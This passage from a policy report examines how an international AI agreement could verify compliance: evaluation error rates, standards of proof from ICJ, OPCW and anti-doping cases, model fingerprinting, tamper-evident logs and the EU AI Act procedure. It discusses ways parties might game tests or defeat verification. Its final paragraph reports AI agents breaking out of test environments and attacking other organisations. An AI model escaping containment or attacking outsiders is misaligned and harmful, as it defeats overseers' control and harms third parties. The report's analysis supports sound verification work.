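The same thing could happen with AI scores. Suppose a laboratory's lenient grader adds 6 percentage points to every score, but the inspectorate allows only for sampling error. With 200 tasks and an intended false-alarm rate of 1%, the inspectorate would bring a charge for any score above 58.2%, and a compliant model whose true rate is 50% would exceed that about 26% of the time. With 2,000 tasks, the charging score would fall to 52.6%, and the same model would exceed it almost every time.

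Bias matters mainly when a model's true score is near the limit. Adding 6 points to the score doesn't change the conclusion about a model at 20% or 90%, but it can make a compliant model at 48% appear to be in breach. A downward bias of the same size would let a model at 54% pass every test.

Inspectors can estimate a bias by measuring standards, samples whose true value they already know, though the IAEA notes that some unknown bias may remain after the correction. An AI inspectorate could use its reference models as standards, but these would have to resemble the suspect model. The Nevada formula worked in Nevada but failed elsewhere, and a correction derived from American models might likewise fail for a Chinese model that uses tools differently.

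### What the parties must settle before the first test

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that nobody can call a treaty verifiable without judging how much risk is acceptable and what counts as significant noncompliance. For an AI agreement, the parties would first have to decide how large a breach matters. If a model that scores 55% on an evaluation worries nobody but one that scores 65% does, the inspectorate needs a high chance of catching the model at 65% and can accept missing the one at 55%.

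The error rates that are tolerable may depend on what the parties have already done. Before the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the United States tested warheads two to seven times larger, and it assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. van der Vink and Paine point out that errors in measuring later tests therefore seemed less important. Similarly, if both parties to an AI agreement already had models that scored 60% on an evaluation, a disputed score of 56% would matter less than if neither had a model that scored above 30%.

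The parties also need to set a false-alarm rate per party per year and say how many tests it covers. They should then measure how much results vary between laboratories in a blind comparison, and use that spread to calculate the guard band. If they choose the guard band first, a government can later argue that it favored its rival. They would have to repeat the comparison as models and harnesses change, because the old spread may no longer apply.

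Both sides should be able to check the calculations behind a charge. The United States kept its values of A and B secret, so Soviet scientists could not recalculate the yields behind the charge against them. An AI inspectorate can keep its tasks secret to prevent cheating and still publish the rule it uses to turn scores into a finding.

Corrections also need a rule, since the 1977 change aroused suspicion partly by clearing tests whose results the government already knew. A technical committee could calculate each correction from reference models alone, before seeing the suspect's score. The correction would then apply to every party's models, including the accuser's.

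A compliant party may also exceed the limit by accident, because a developer can't predict a score exactly, just as a bomb designer can't predict a yield exactly. van der Vink and Paine describe a provision in the test treaties, known as the "whoops" clause, which allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Under the text reproduced in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the two governments would not treat these as violations, but either could ask for consultations. An AI agreement could include a similar allowance.

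A treaty also needs a procedure for scores that are too high to ignore but too low to support a charge. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings in order of severity. The inspectorate could request clarification, investigate the suspicious site more closely, ask for more intrusive access or, in an extreme case, demand that the party switch off some of its computers during the inquiry. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that a party can't build up a large violation through a series of doubtful cases. Without such penalties, a party could use its allowance for accidents every year and treat the guard band as part of the limit.

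## How much proof international bodies have required

Even if the parties to an AI agreement settled all these numbers in advance, a court or other body would still have to decide whether a particular government had broken the agreement. International law has no general rule about how sure that body must be. Courts, councils and teams of investigators have each used their own standard of proof, sometimes without stating it.

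*Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) identifies three standards of proof in the judgments of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states. Under the prima facie standard, the judges treat one side's evidence as conclusive if the other side doesn't rebut it. Under the preponderance standard, a claim has to be more likely true than false. For the gravest charges, the Court has required something close to certainty.

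### Four cases at the International Court

In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain argued that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines in collusion with Albania, or that Albania had at least known about them. The judges treated these two claims differently in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949).

To support the collusion claim, Britain relied on a naval officer who said he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers a few days before the explosions. The Court held that his testimony did not prove those ships had laid the mines, and that such a serious charge required more certainty.

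Britain had no direct evidence of what Albania knew either, because Albania controlled the coast. The Court decided that this control did not shift the burden of proof to Albania, but it allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse" to inference and circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. The circumstantial evidence included Albania's close watch on the channel and its firing towards foreign ships. Also, after the British navy found the minefield, Albania complained to the UN about the British ships but not about whoever had mined its waters.

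The Court also sent its experts to Albania to run a test, because their first report was inconclusive. Albanian officials and experts from both sides watched. On a moonless night, people at a lookout post could hear a boat without lights 1,800 metres away and first saw it at 570 metres. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the coast, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying.

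A state that suspects a secret training run in another country is in much the same position as Britain in the Corfu Channel case. Under the court's reasoning there, it could combine a surprising test score with electricity records, chip purchases and the suspected state's odd silence. But it would have to rule out each innocent explanation, such as leaked answers or a lenient grader, to leave no reasonable doubt.

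In 2003, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had not met its burden of proof in claiming self-defence for its attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States said it was responding to a missile that hit a tanker under its flag and a mine that damaged one of its warships. For the missile, it offered satellite images, expert reports and a statement from a Kuwaiti officer who had seen a missile pass overhead. The Court found the images too unclear and the officer's statement, made ten years later, unreliable. The two sides' experts disagreed about the missile's range and flight path, but the Court saw no need to choose between them because there was no direct evidence of which type of missile had struck the tanker.

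The evidence about the mine was stronger, because other mines found nearby had serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. The Court still called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since Iran and Iraq had both been laying mines. An AI developer could make a similar defence if investigators found a forbidden model on a foreign server. A statistical signature might show whose model it came from, but someone else could have stolen that model and trained it further.

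The Court also gave little weight to shipping publications that blamed Iran, because it could not tell what sources they had relied on. It repeated an earlier warning that many reports of a fact are worth no more than one if they all come from the same source. By the same reasoning, if ten governments endorse one laboratory's evaluation score, their endorsements add nothing to the evidence.

The International Court of Justice held by 14 votes to 2 in *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003) that US attacks on Iranian oil platforms were not justified as measures to protect essential American security interests, but it rejected Iran's own claim on other grounds. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003) that the Court had said who bore the burden of proof but not what standard they had to meet. She saw general agreement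 among judges that a graver charge requires more confidence in the evidence.

The Court was more explicit when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. Bosnia argued for the balance of probabilities because it was alleging a breach of treaty, not a crime. Serbia wanted proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. The International Court of Justice (2007) required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had happened and that Serbia was responsible for it. For the lesser charges of failing to prevent and punish genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to their seriousness. It found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had failed to prevent it at Srebrenica.

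Two of the Court's rules on evidence in that case would matter to an AI inspectorate. The Court treats material prepared specially for a case with caution, and an accuser's own evaluation would usually be such material. The Court also refused to give weight to decisions that another tribunal had made on a lower standard of proof. In 2005, that tribunal let a genocide charge against one Bosnian Serb leader go forward because a court could have convicted him on the prosecution's evidence, but it acquitted him of the charge a year later.

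Of the four cases, *Pulp Mills* (2010) is the closest to a dispute over test results. Argentina claimed that a mill in Uruguay was polluting the river on their border, and both governments filed large amounts of conflicting scientific data. Some of their experts spoke as counsel and so could not be cross-examined, which worried the Court, according to International Law Observer's *ICJ delivers judgment in Pulp Mills dispute*. The judges weighed the data themselves. The Court's press release says they found that Uruguay had broken its duty to cooperate with Argentina while planning the mills, but not its duties to protect the environment.

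In their joint dissent, *Pulp Mills (Joint Diss. Op.)* (2010), Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma called the Court's traditional methods deficient for assessing complex scientific facts. Their criticism was fair, since the Court had sent its own experts to Albania 61 years earlier and could have done something similar here. Judges faced with two laboratories' scores for the same model would need that kind of help even more because a model, unlike a river, can behave differently when the test setup changes.

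### Syria and the graded scale

Investigators of chemical attacks in Syria stated their standards more openly. In August 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran, to identify those responsible. The Mechanism graded its evidence as overwhelming (highly convincing), substantial (very solid) or sufficient (credible and reliable enough for a finding), and made no finding on weaker evidence.

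In 2016 the mechanism examined nine attacks and found enough evidence to attribute four, three to Syrian government forces and one to the Islamic State. Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on these findings. In October 2017 the mechanism reported that it was confident the Syrian government had released sarin at Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia objected, among other things, that the investigators had never visited the town. It vetoed the renewal of their mandate, and the mechanism closed in November.

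The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention then gave the job to the OPCW, by 82 votes to 24. Its Investigation and Identification Team asks whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that a suspect carried out an attack. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use this standard, which is well below what a criminal court requires. The team has stressed that it is not a court and can't make a final finding of noncompliance. In April 2020 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017.

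In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council responded to the investigators' finding by giving Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used and the places where it had made and stored them. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the full membership voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the organisation, the first time it had done this to a member. The investigators' finding met only a modest standard of proof, but Syria had plainly failed to do what the Council asked.

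Some governments acted before any international finding. The United States struck a Syrian airbase three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, more than six months before the mechanism found the Syrian government responsible. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week after an attack in Douma, before OPCW inspectors had reached the site.

### The dispute over Douma

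The OPCW's report on Douma, published in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The investigators had no mandate to identify who was responsible. Two inspectors who had worked on the investigation disputed the report's conclusion about chemical use, and their documents leaked.

Ian Henderson, an engineer, had studied the two gas cylinders found at the scene and thought it more likely that somebody had placed them by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them, which would point away from the Syrian government. Brendan Whelan, a chemist, objected that the laboratories had found only traces of chlorinated chemicals, which could have come from ordinary sources such as bleach. He complained that managers had altered an earlier draft in ways that misrepresented the evidence.

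An OPCW inquiry reported in February 2020 that Henderson had supported the team without being a member of it, and that Whelan had left the organisation months before the work was finished. The director-general, Fernando Arias, described them as people "who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". Both men replied that he had played down their roles. Henderson said he served with the team in Douma and inspected the places where the cylinders lay, and Whelan said he was the main author of the original draft. Henderson had already told Security Council members that science and engineering should settle the matter.

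The inquiry dealt with leaks of confidential information, so it could not answer the technical objections. The Investigation and Identification Team answered them more fully in January 2023, when it reported on 70 samples, 66 witness statements, models of how the gas had spread and simulations of the cylinders' fall. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. It also investigated the theory that somebody had staged the scene and found no concrete evidence for it. Syria and Russia rejected the report.

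The 2023 report makes a strong case, but it took almost five years, and the OPCW would have been in a better position in 2019 if it had published the inspectors' objections along with its replies to them. How much such a dissent matters also depends on the standard of proof. A body can have reasonable grounds for a finding even if one of its engineers disagrees, but it would struggle to call the same evidence fully conclusive until it had shown where he went wrong.

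### Why a false-alarm rate is not a standard of proof

None of these bodies stated its standard as an error rate. False-alarm rates and p-values give the chance of a high score if the model complies. A court instead has to judge how probable a breach is, given the score, the logs, witness testimony and the party's explanation.

The two are connected by Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is

odds of a breach after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

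The likelihood ratio is the probability of the score if the party were in breach, divided by its probability if the party complied. To calculate it, the judges have to specify what kind of breach they suspect, which isn't necessary for a p-value.

With 200 tasks and the assumed 5-point spread between laboratories, a model with a true rate of 60% is about 1.3 times as likely to score 56% as a model at exactly the 50% limit, so that score hardly changes the odds. If the accuser claims a true rate of 70%, the same score counts against the charge, because a compliant model at 50% is about nine times as likely to produce it. The p-value is 0.16 in both cases.

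A score of 64% is high enough for a rule with a 1% false-alarm rate, but that rate alone does not justify a lawyer telling the judges that they can be 99% sure of a breach. The likelihood ratio is only about 11 if the suspected true rate is 60%, and about 8 if it is 70%. If the other evidence had made a breach as likely as not, the score would raise its probability to about 90%. If the other evidence had put it at 10%, the score would raise it only to about half.

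Judges seldom do this arithmetic, and they would disagree about the starting odds if they did. But the arithmetic shows why an inspectorate can't meet a legal standard just by lowering its false-alarm rate. If the judges think there is a one-in-five chance that the evaluators tested the wrong model, adding more tasks won't make the evidence fully conclusive.

### What it takes to know an error rate

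Error rates help a court decide how far to trust a method. In 1993 the US Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Under that decision, before a jury hears scientific evidence, the judge can consider the method's known or potential error rate and the standards that control its use. The judge can also ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether they generally accept it.

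For decades, courts heard evidence from many forensic methods whose error rates had not been measured. In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists who advised President Obama, reviewed methods such as matching fingerprints, bite marks and bullets. It held that an examiner's experience could not substitute for data. Measuring a method's error rate requires giving many examiners samples whose source the organisers know, under realistic conditions, and counting the mistakes.

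The council found only one properly designed study of whether examiners can match cartridge cases to the gun that fired them. In that study, 218 examiners made 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. They correctly ruled out a match 1,421 times, wrongly declared a match 22 times and called the other 735 comparisons inconclusive. The false-positive rate is about one in 66 if the inconclusive answers are excluded (22 of 1,443) and about one in 99 if they are included. Allowing for sampling error, the council estimated that the first rate could be as high as one in 46.

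In most of the other studies, the examiners knew that the right gun was always among the choices, so they could work by elimination, and they made only about one false match in 5,000. Tests of AI evaluators could easily repeat this flaw. If an inspectorate gave evaluators two reference models and told them that exactly one could hack, the evaluators would look far better than they are. Some packages should contain no capable model, and the evaluators shouldn't know which.

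The council also distinguished between whether a method is sound and whether an examiner applied it properly. A sound method proves little if the examiner was careless or skipped a step, so examiners should pass proficiency tests and keep full records. The Justice Department declined to adopt the council's recommendations on what evidence courts should admit, and courts have continued to accept much of the evidence the council criticised.

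American rule-makers have considered a similar check for machine-produced evidence presented without an expert to vouch for it. The first draft of Federal Rule of Evidence 707, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have applied the reliability tests for expert witnesses to all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of basic scientific instruments. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that most commentators found the term "machine-generated evidence" too broad, while a few thought there was no problem to solve yet.

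The redraft covers only artificial intelligence. The side offering the evidence would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. A judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commentators had suggested unbiased validation tests for this purpose.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the proposed rule was more than three years away. In June the advisory committee's parent body decided not to act on it for now, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that the advisory committee had scheduled a conference with technical experts for 15 October.

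Neither Daubert nor Rule 707 would bind an international body, which usually admits almost all evidence and decides later how much weight to give it. The redraft would still be a sensible model for one part of an evaluation. When an AI model grades another model's work, its verdicts are also AI output, and an inspectorate should have someone who can explain why they are reliable. Furman's committee also warns about using a system for purposes its makers did not intend. A grader that a company built to compare its own products would be a good example if it were used to decide whether a state had broken a treaty.

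### Matching the standard to the consequence

A mistaken request for information takes up some of a compliant party's staff time, but a mistaken suspension could wreck the agreement. Let W be the harm of taking a step against a compliant party and M the harm of failing to take it against a violator. The step is worth taking when the probability of a breach exceeds W/(W + M). If an unnecessary request does a tenth as much harm as a missed one, the inspectorate should request information once a breach is about 9% likely. When W is nine times M, the threshold is 90%.

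An AI agreement could set out the steps like this.

| Step | How sure the deciding body must be | What evaluations could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential request for information | A credible sign of a breach, not yet explained | One score above the limit, from a test that a harmless control model failed |
| Inspection | Reasonable suspicion, with written reasons | A second high score on fresh tasks, or one high score and a gap in the records |
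| Temporary restriction on the model | Reasonable grounds to believe there is a breach | Scores above the guard band from at least two laboratories |
| Public finding of breach | Clear and convincing evidence, with innocent explanations investigated | The same scores, with measured error rates, full records and support from other evidence |
| Suspension of rights | A finding of breach, and a refusal to correct it by a deadline | Nothing further, unless the party claims to have fixed the model |

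The standard of proof for the temporary restriction is the hardest to set, because the restriction is costly for a compliant developer, but a dangerous model can cause harm while the inspectorate waits for clear proof. A short time limit would help, since the restriction would lapse unless the inspectorate obtained stronger evidence. The last row follows the Syrian case, in which the suspension came only after Syria had ignored a specific request.

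A critic could object that a scale like this invites accusations at its lowest level. A government that can't prove a breach could repeatedly demand information and tell the press each time that its rival was under investigation. Few newspaper readers know how "reasonable grounds" differs from proof, so a few headlines would do most of the damage of a formal finding. A single high standard would require the government to prove its case before making an accusation.

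The governments that bombed Syria in 2017 and 2018 relied on their own intelligence and their own idea of sufficient proof. This suggests that if an AI agreement offered no step short of a full charge, a suspicious government would probably make its accusation at a press conference, where no standard of proof applies. A confidential request at least obliges the government to state its reasons and gives the accused a chance to answer before the accusation is made public.

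The parties can also limit what an accuser gains from the lower steps. They could cap the number of requests and make the accuser pay for those that prove baseless. They could also follow the International Court's approach in the Bosnian case and give no weight, at a later stage, to an earlier decision made on a lower standard. Only the evidence behind a request, not the request itself, could then count towards a finding of breach. Since confidential documents can leak, as they did after Douma, the inspectorate should also word each request so that it would do little harm if published, for example by asking how a model was trained without suggesting that anyone had cheated.

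## How an accused state could test and contest a finding

Suppose the suspect model in the hypothetical case had scored 66% on the 200 tasks instead of 56%. With a 5-point spread between laboratories, 66% would be just high enough for a charge under a rule with a 1% false-alarm rate. The accused state denies the breach. Before it can argue about the score, it needs to know which model the inspectorate tested and how. It may then want someone else to repeat the test.

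### Proving which model the inspectorate tested

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, stored in ordinary files. A cryptographic hash function can reduce any file to a short fingerprint, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single number gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. A party could therefore give the inspectorate a fingerprint when it declares a model, without revealing the weights. If the file in the testing laboratory later has the same fingerprint, neither side can plausibly claim that someone altered it.

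A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the party uses that file, because the party could declare a weak model and run a stronger one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't easily inspect or change. The processor would compute a fingerprint of the weights and code it is running and sign it with a secret key. An inspector could then compare the signed fingerprint from the test with one from the party's data centre. Rerunning part of a declared training run could also show whether it produces the same weights.

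Software companies routinely use fingerprints so customers can check downloads. The signed version is less mature. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered the problem mostly solved in principle and estimated that a working system was one to four years away. Nvidia's protected mode then worked only for a model running on a single chip, and the company had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. MIRI's *Summary* of their work, published in March 2026, still expected minimal versions "soon" and warned that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state.

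At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, athletes' urine went into bottles that experts believed could not be reopened without visible damage. Russia's security service found a way to open them. At night, staff passed bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall and replaced the urine with clean samples. An investigator later found scratches inside the caps and samples with more salt than human urine can contain. Inspectors who rely on a secure chip should likewise look for signs that someone has defeated it.

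Fingerprints also show only whether two files are identical, not whether they are similar. If a developer stores the weights with fewer decimal places to save memory, the fingerprint changes even though the model behaves almost the same. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, so this problem would be common. They suggest a cryptographic audit trail, a protected record of every change to a model, which could show that one version differs from another only by small edits.

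Less technical methods are available sooner. Inspectors could watch the developer's staff run the tests, or both sides could use a data centre they both trust. Scher and Thiergart also mention that a state could steal a rival's model and test it. The thief may learn a lot from a stolen copy, but the copy would be poor evidence in a public dispute, because the accused could deny that the file was its own and refuse to provide a fingerprint for comparison.

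The accused also has to know that the test logs include every run, not just the one with the highest score. The software can put a fingerprint of each log entry into the next one, so that if an entry is removed, the fingerprints no longer match. If the inspectorate sends the accused the latest fingerprint every evening, it can't later rewrite the whole log without the accused noticing. This doesn't reveal runs that were never logged, so besides registering its tests in advance, the inspectorate would have to account for the testing computers' time.

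An independent copy can also expose a false log. In January 2019 the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) obtained the database of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory. WADA compared it with an older copy it already had from a whistleblower and found that someone had removed hundreds of suspicious results. In December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears appeals in doping cases, held that Russia's anti-doping agency had broken the rules.

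### Why the same model can give different answers

Two runs with the same weights and prompt can produce different text. Testers can remove the variation that comes from choosing words at random by always taking the most probable word or by starting the random number generator from the same point.

Differences in rounding can still change a model's output. In a common format for storing numbers, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000, because the format doesn't hold enough digits. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. To choose each word, a model adds up a huge number of values, and the order depends on the chip, the software and sometimes how many other requests the computer is handling. When two words are almost equally probable, these rounding differences can change which one the model chooses.

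The accused therefore can't prove tampering just by running its own copy and getting different transcripts. Without a fingerprint, experts could check whether the model was swapped by giving both copies several hundred fixed prompts and comparing the probabilities they assign to the next word. Rounding should change these probabilities only slightly, while those of two unrelated models would differ much more.

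Scores will also vary between laboratories even when both test honestly. Given the assumed spread, two tests of a model with a true rate of 60% would differ by at least 8 points about 35% of the time, so a retest score of 58% after a first score of 66% would be no reason to suspect dishonesty.

### What the accused needs to see

To find errors in an evaluation, an accused state needs the tasks, the transcripts and the grading rules. The score alone won't show that an instruction named the wrong file or that a grader passed half-finished work. When the United States accused Russia of a treaty violation in 2014, Russia could complain that it didn't know which missile the Americans meant. A government that received only a percentage could make a similar complaint.

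But releasing everything would ruin the test, because developers could train their models on the tasks. The transcripts may also contain dangerous knowledge, such as a working method of breaking into widely used software. Showing them to the accused is less dangerous than circulating them widely, because the accused's own model wrote them and could probably write similar ones again. The tasks are riskier to show the accused, because they may reveal weaknesses in the accuser's own networks.

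One solution is for the inspectorate to release part of the material. The model passed 132 of its 200 tasks. If graders had wrongly passed four of them, the correct score would be 64%, and the charge would fail under a rule that requires more than 64%. If the inspectorate released 20 of the passed tasks, chosen by lot, the accused would have a 49% chance of seeing at least one of the errors. With 60 tasks, the chance would be 91%, but the inspectorate would then have to retire all 60. Finding rare errors therefore requires releasing many more tasks than finding common ones. Choosing the tasks by lot prevents an accuser from releasing only the best ones.

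Another approach is to let cleared experts read the full file on the accused's behalf. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the European Commission's procedure for investigating makers of general-purpose AI models, allows this once the Commission has sent a company its preliminary findings. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may then read the file without redactions, but they can't work for the company or show it what they have read. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years after the investigation, the Commission must be told. The Commission can still withhold a document from these experts in exceptional cases.

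Cleared experts can find technical mistakes, but they can't ask the developer about the details. An expert who reads that the model used an unusual tool may not know that the developer's own version has no access to it. British courts have the same difficulty in cases involving secret intelligence, where a special advocate represents a person's interests but normally can't discuss the evidence with that person after seeing it. The EU regulation eases this a little by giving the experts a week to request redacted versions that the company may see.

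A neutral panel could instead examine the whole file and give both governments its conclusions. This exposes the tasks to the fewest people, and the panel can question each side separately. But the accused would have to trust the panel without seeing the file, and a panel of diplomats might miss a fault that the developer's engineers would notice at once. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of an AI reviewer, trusted by both sides, that would examine secret material and reveal only its conclusion. They acknowledge that the AI would have to be capable, trustworthy and hard to manipulate. The accused might well object to this reviewer too.

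The three methods work better together. The accused could receive a random part of the tasks, its cleared experts could see the rest, and a panel could decide whether an alleged error justifies releasing more. General grading rules could go to every party before testing begins, since they reveal much less than the answers do.

### Grounds for a challenge

An agreement could list the objections that an accused state may raise and say what follows if it is right.

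| Ground | Evidence that would support it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or altered model | The fingerprints don't match, and no recorded change explains why | The inspectorate withdraws the score |
| Faulty tasks | Experts find missing files, wrong answers or leaked solutions | The panel removes the tasks and recalculates the score |
| Biased harness | A harmless control model also scores well in it | Another laboratory repeats the test with its own harness |
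| Excessive elicitation | The logs show more attempts, computing time or training than the agreement allows | Only runs within the allowance count |
| Misgrading | New graders, unaware of the first verdicts, reach different ones | The new graders mark every run |

Excessive elicitation is the hardest of these to judge if the treaty doesn't limit elicitation effort. A retest with the same effort would produce a similar score, and the two sides would still disagree about whether the effort was fair.

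An accused state will look for faulty tasks among the ones its model passed. But faults can also lower a score, so the panel should have somebody examine the failed tasks just as carefully. If six of those tasks were unsolvable because of a broken file, removing them will raise the model's pass rate. Asking for a full review would therefore be risky for the accused, which might discourage challenges with little basis.

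### The second sample in anti-doping cases

Athletes have challenged doping findings for decades. An athlete who gives a urine sample divides it between two bottles, A and B, and seals both. A laboratory accredited by the World Anti-Doping Agency tests the A sample. If it finds a banned substance, the athlete can ask for a test of the B sample, attend or send a representative to watch, and request the laboratory's records. If the B sample doesn't confirm the finding, the authorities treat the test as negative and lift any provisional suspension based on it.

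In 2006, the American sprinter Marion Jones's A sample indicated EPO, a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells, but her B sample did not confirm it and the case ended. The next year she admitted that she had taken a steroid around the time of the 2000 Olympics. It was right to end the case when the laboratory couldn't confirm its first result, but the B sample was not evidence that she had never doped.

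The same laboratory normally tests both bottles, so testing the B sample can reveal contamination or a mix-up but is unlikely to reveal a flawed method. The athlete has to challenge the method before arbitrators, who presume that an accredited laboratory followed the international standard. If the athlete shows that the laboratory departed from the standard in a way that could reasonably have caused the result, the authorities must prove that the departure didn't cause it.

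Floyd Landis, who finished first in the 2006 Tour de France, persuaded arbitrators that a French laboratory had broken the rules in its initial testosterone test. He still lost by two votes to one, because a more precise test of carbon isotopes had also found synthetic testosterone. An AI agreement could likewise provide that a faulty task does not overturn a finding if the model would have exceeded the charging score with that task excluded.

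The Estonian skier Andrus Veerpalu had more success by challenging the limit itself. He tested positive for growth hormone in 2011, and his B sample confirmed the result. The body produces this hormone naturally, so the test relies on a numerical limit to separate normal results from suspicious ones. In 2013 the Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted that the test was reliable and said that many factors suggested he had taken the hormone. It cleared him anyway, because his accusers had not shown that the limit was reliable. The judges had doubts about the number of samples behind it, the exclusion of some data and the statistical model. An AI inspectorate with a good test and a poorly justified guard band could lose its case in the same way.

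### When the retest disagrees

An AI equivalent of the B sample would be an encrypted copy of the model that both sides seal before testing. They could split the key so that neither can open the copy alone. The copy should include the software and settings as well as the weights.

The agreement should name several possible referee laboratories in advance and require that one be chosen by lot for each case, to avoid repeating the first laboratory's bias. The referee would use new tasks from the same class and wouldn't know the first score. Under the EU regulation, the test of independence covers an expert's ownership, staff and contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Negotiators could borrow that test and add ties to governments.

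Suppose the first score is 66% and the referee's retest gives 58%. The anti-doping rule would clear the state because the retest did not also exceed 64%. That rule works well when a properly run B test nearly always agrees with the A test, as it does for most banned substances. But two AI scores near a limit will often fall on opposite sides of it by chance, so the rule would clear many violators. An alternative is to average the scores. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the average from two laboratories has to exceed about 60%. Here it is 62%, so the finding would stand.

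The choice affects both kinds of error. Under the anti-doping rule, where both scores must exceed 64%, the inspectorate would wrongly find against a model at exactly 50% about 0.01% of the time and catch a model at 70% about 70% of the time. If instead the first score must exceed 64% and the average must exceed 60%, the false-alarm rate rises to about 0.3% and the detection rate to about 83%. States should prefer the anti-doping rule if they fear false accusations most, and the average if they worry more about missed breaches.

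Neither rule works when the results are very far apart. If the referee got 40%, the 26-point gap would be about three times its standard error, and the most likely explanation would be a mistake in one of the tests. The panel should then find the mistake before anyone averages the results.

The accused should get only one retest unless the first was faulty. A violator with an even chance of passing each retest has an 88% chance of passing at least one of three.

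Deadlines would have to be short because the technology changes within months. An agreement might give the accused two weeks to request a retest and the referee a month to finish it, with extra time if the accuser is late in handing over the logs. If the accused missed its deadline without good reason, the first score would stand.

Until the retest is finished, the parties could freeze the model's wider release while letting existing users keep access. The freeze should end automatically if the retest clears the model. Under anti-doping rules, an athlete's suspension ends in the same way, and the athlete may rejoin the competition if that is still possible. But an athlete who has missed the final can't compete in it later, and a developer may never win back the customers it loses during a freeze.

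### The European Union's procedure

The EU AI Act provides the closest working procedure for AI. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The detailed rules followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

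The Commission can evaluate a model when a company's documents don't settle whether it complies, or when it needs to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, including anything the company's own employees can access. It can also appoint outside experts to test the model. The company can object that an expert isn't independent, but the expert will be dismissed only if the company proves this "manifestly and unequivocally", the expert's circumstances have changed in a way that raises serious doubt about their independence, or the expert fails to protect secrets.

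Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence, and the company can ask for more time. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings if it finds a prima facie breach and a risk of serious damage. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

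A company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

The procedure has no equivalent of the B sample. A company still has its model and can submit its own test results, but it has no right to have a referee laboratory repeat the Commission's test. It may not know what the testers did, because the Commission can make it switch off logging of their activity. This protects secret tasks and makes it harder to train a model on them, but it leaves the company dependent on the Commission's records. The Commission must give the company every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, subject to redactions. The company's right of access doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents, and the regulation has no rule on whether test transcripts and graders' notes count as internal.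 A company that loses a case over a score will probably ask a court to decide whether they do.

No such case exists yet. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set covered safety, outside testing and how models are monitored after release. Another, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. The requests followed a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) says the requests may precede a formal investigation. The Commission is also building secure environments so that it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

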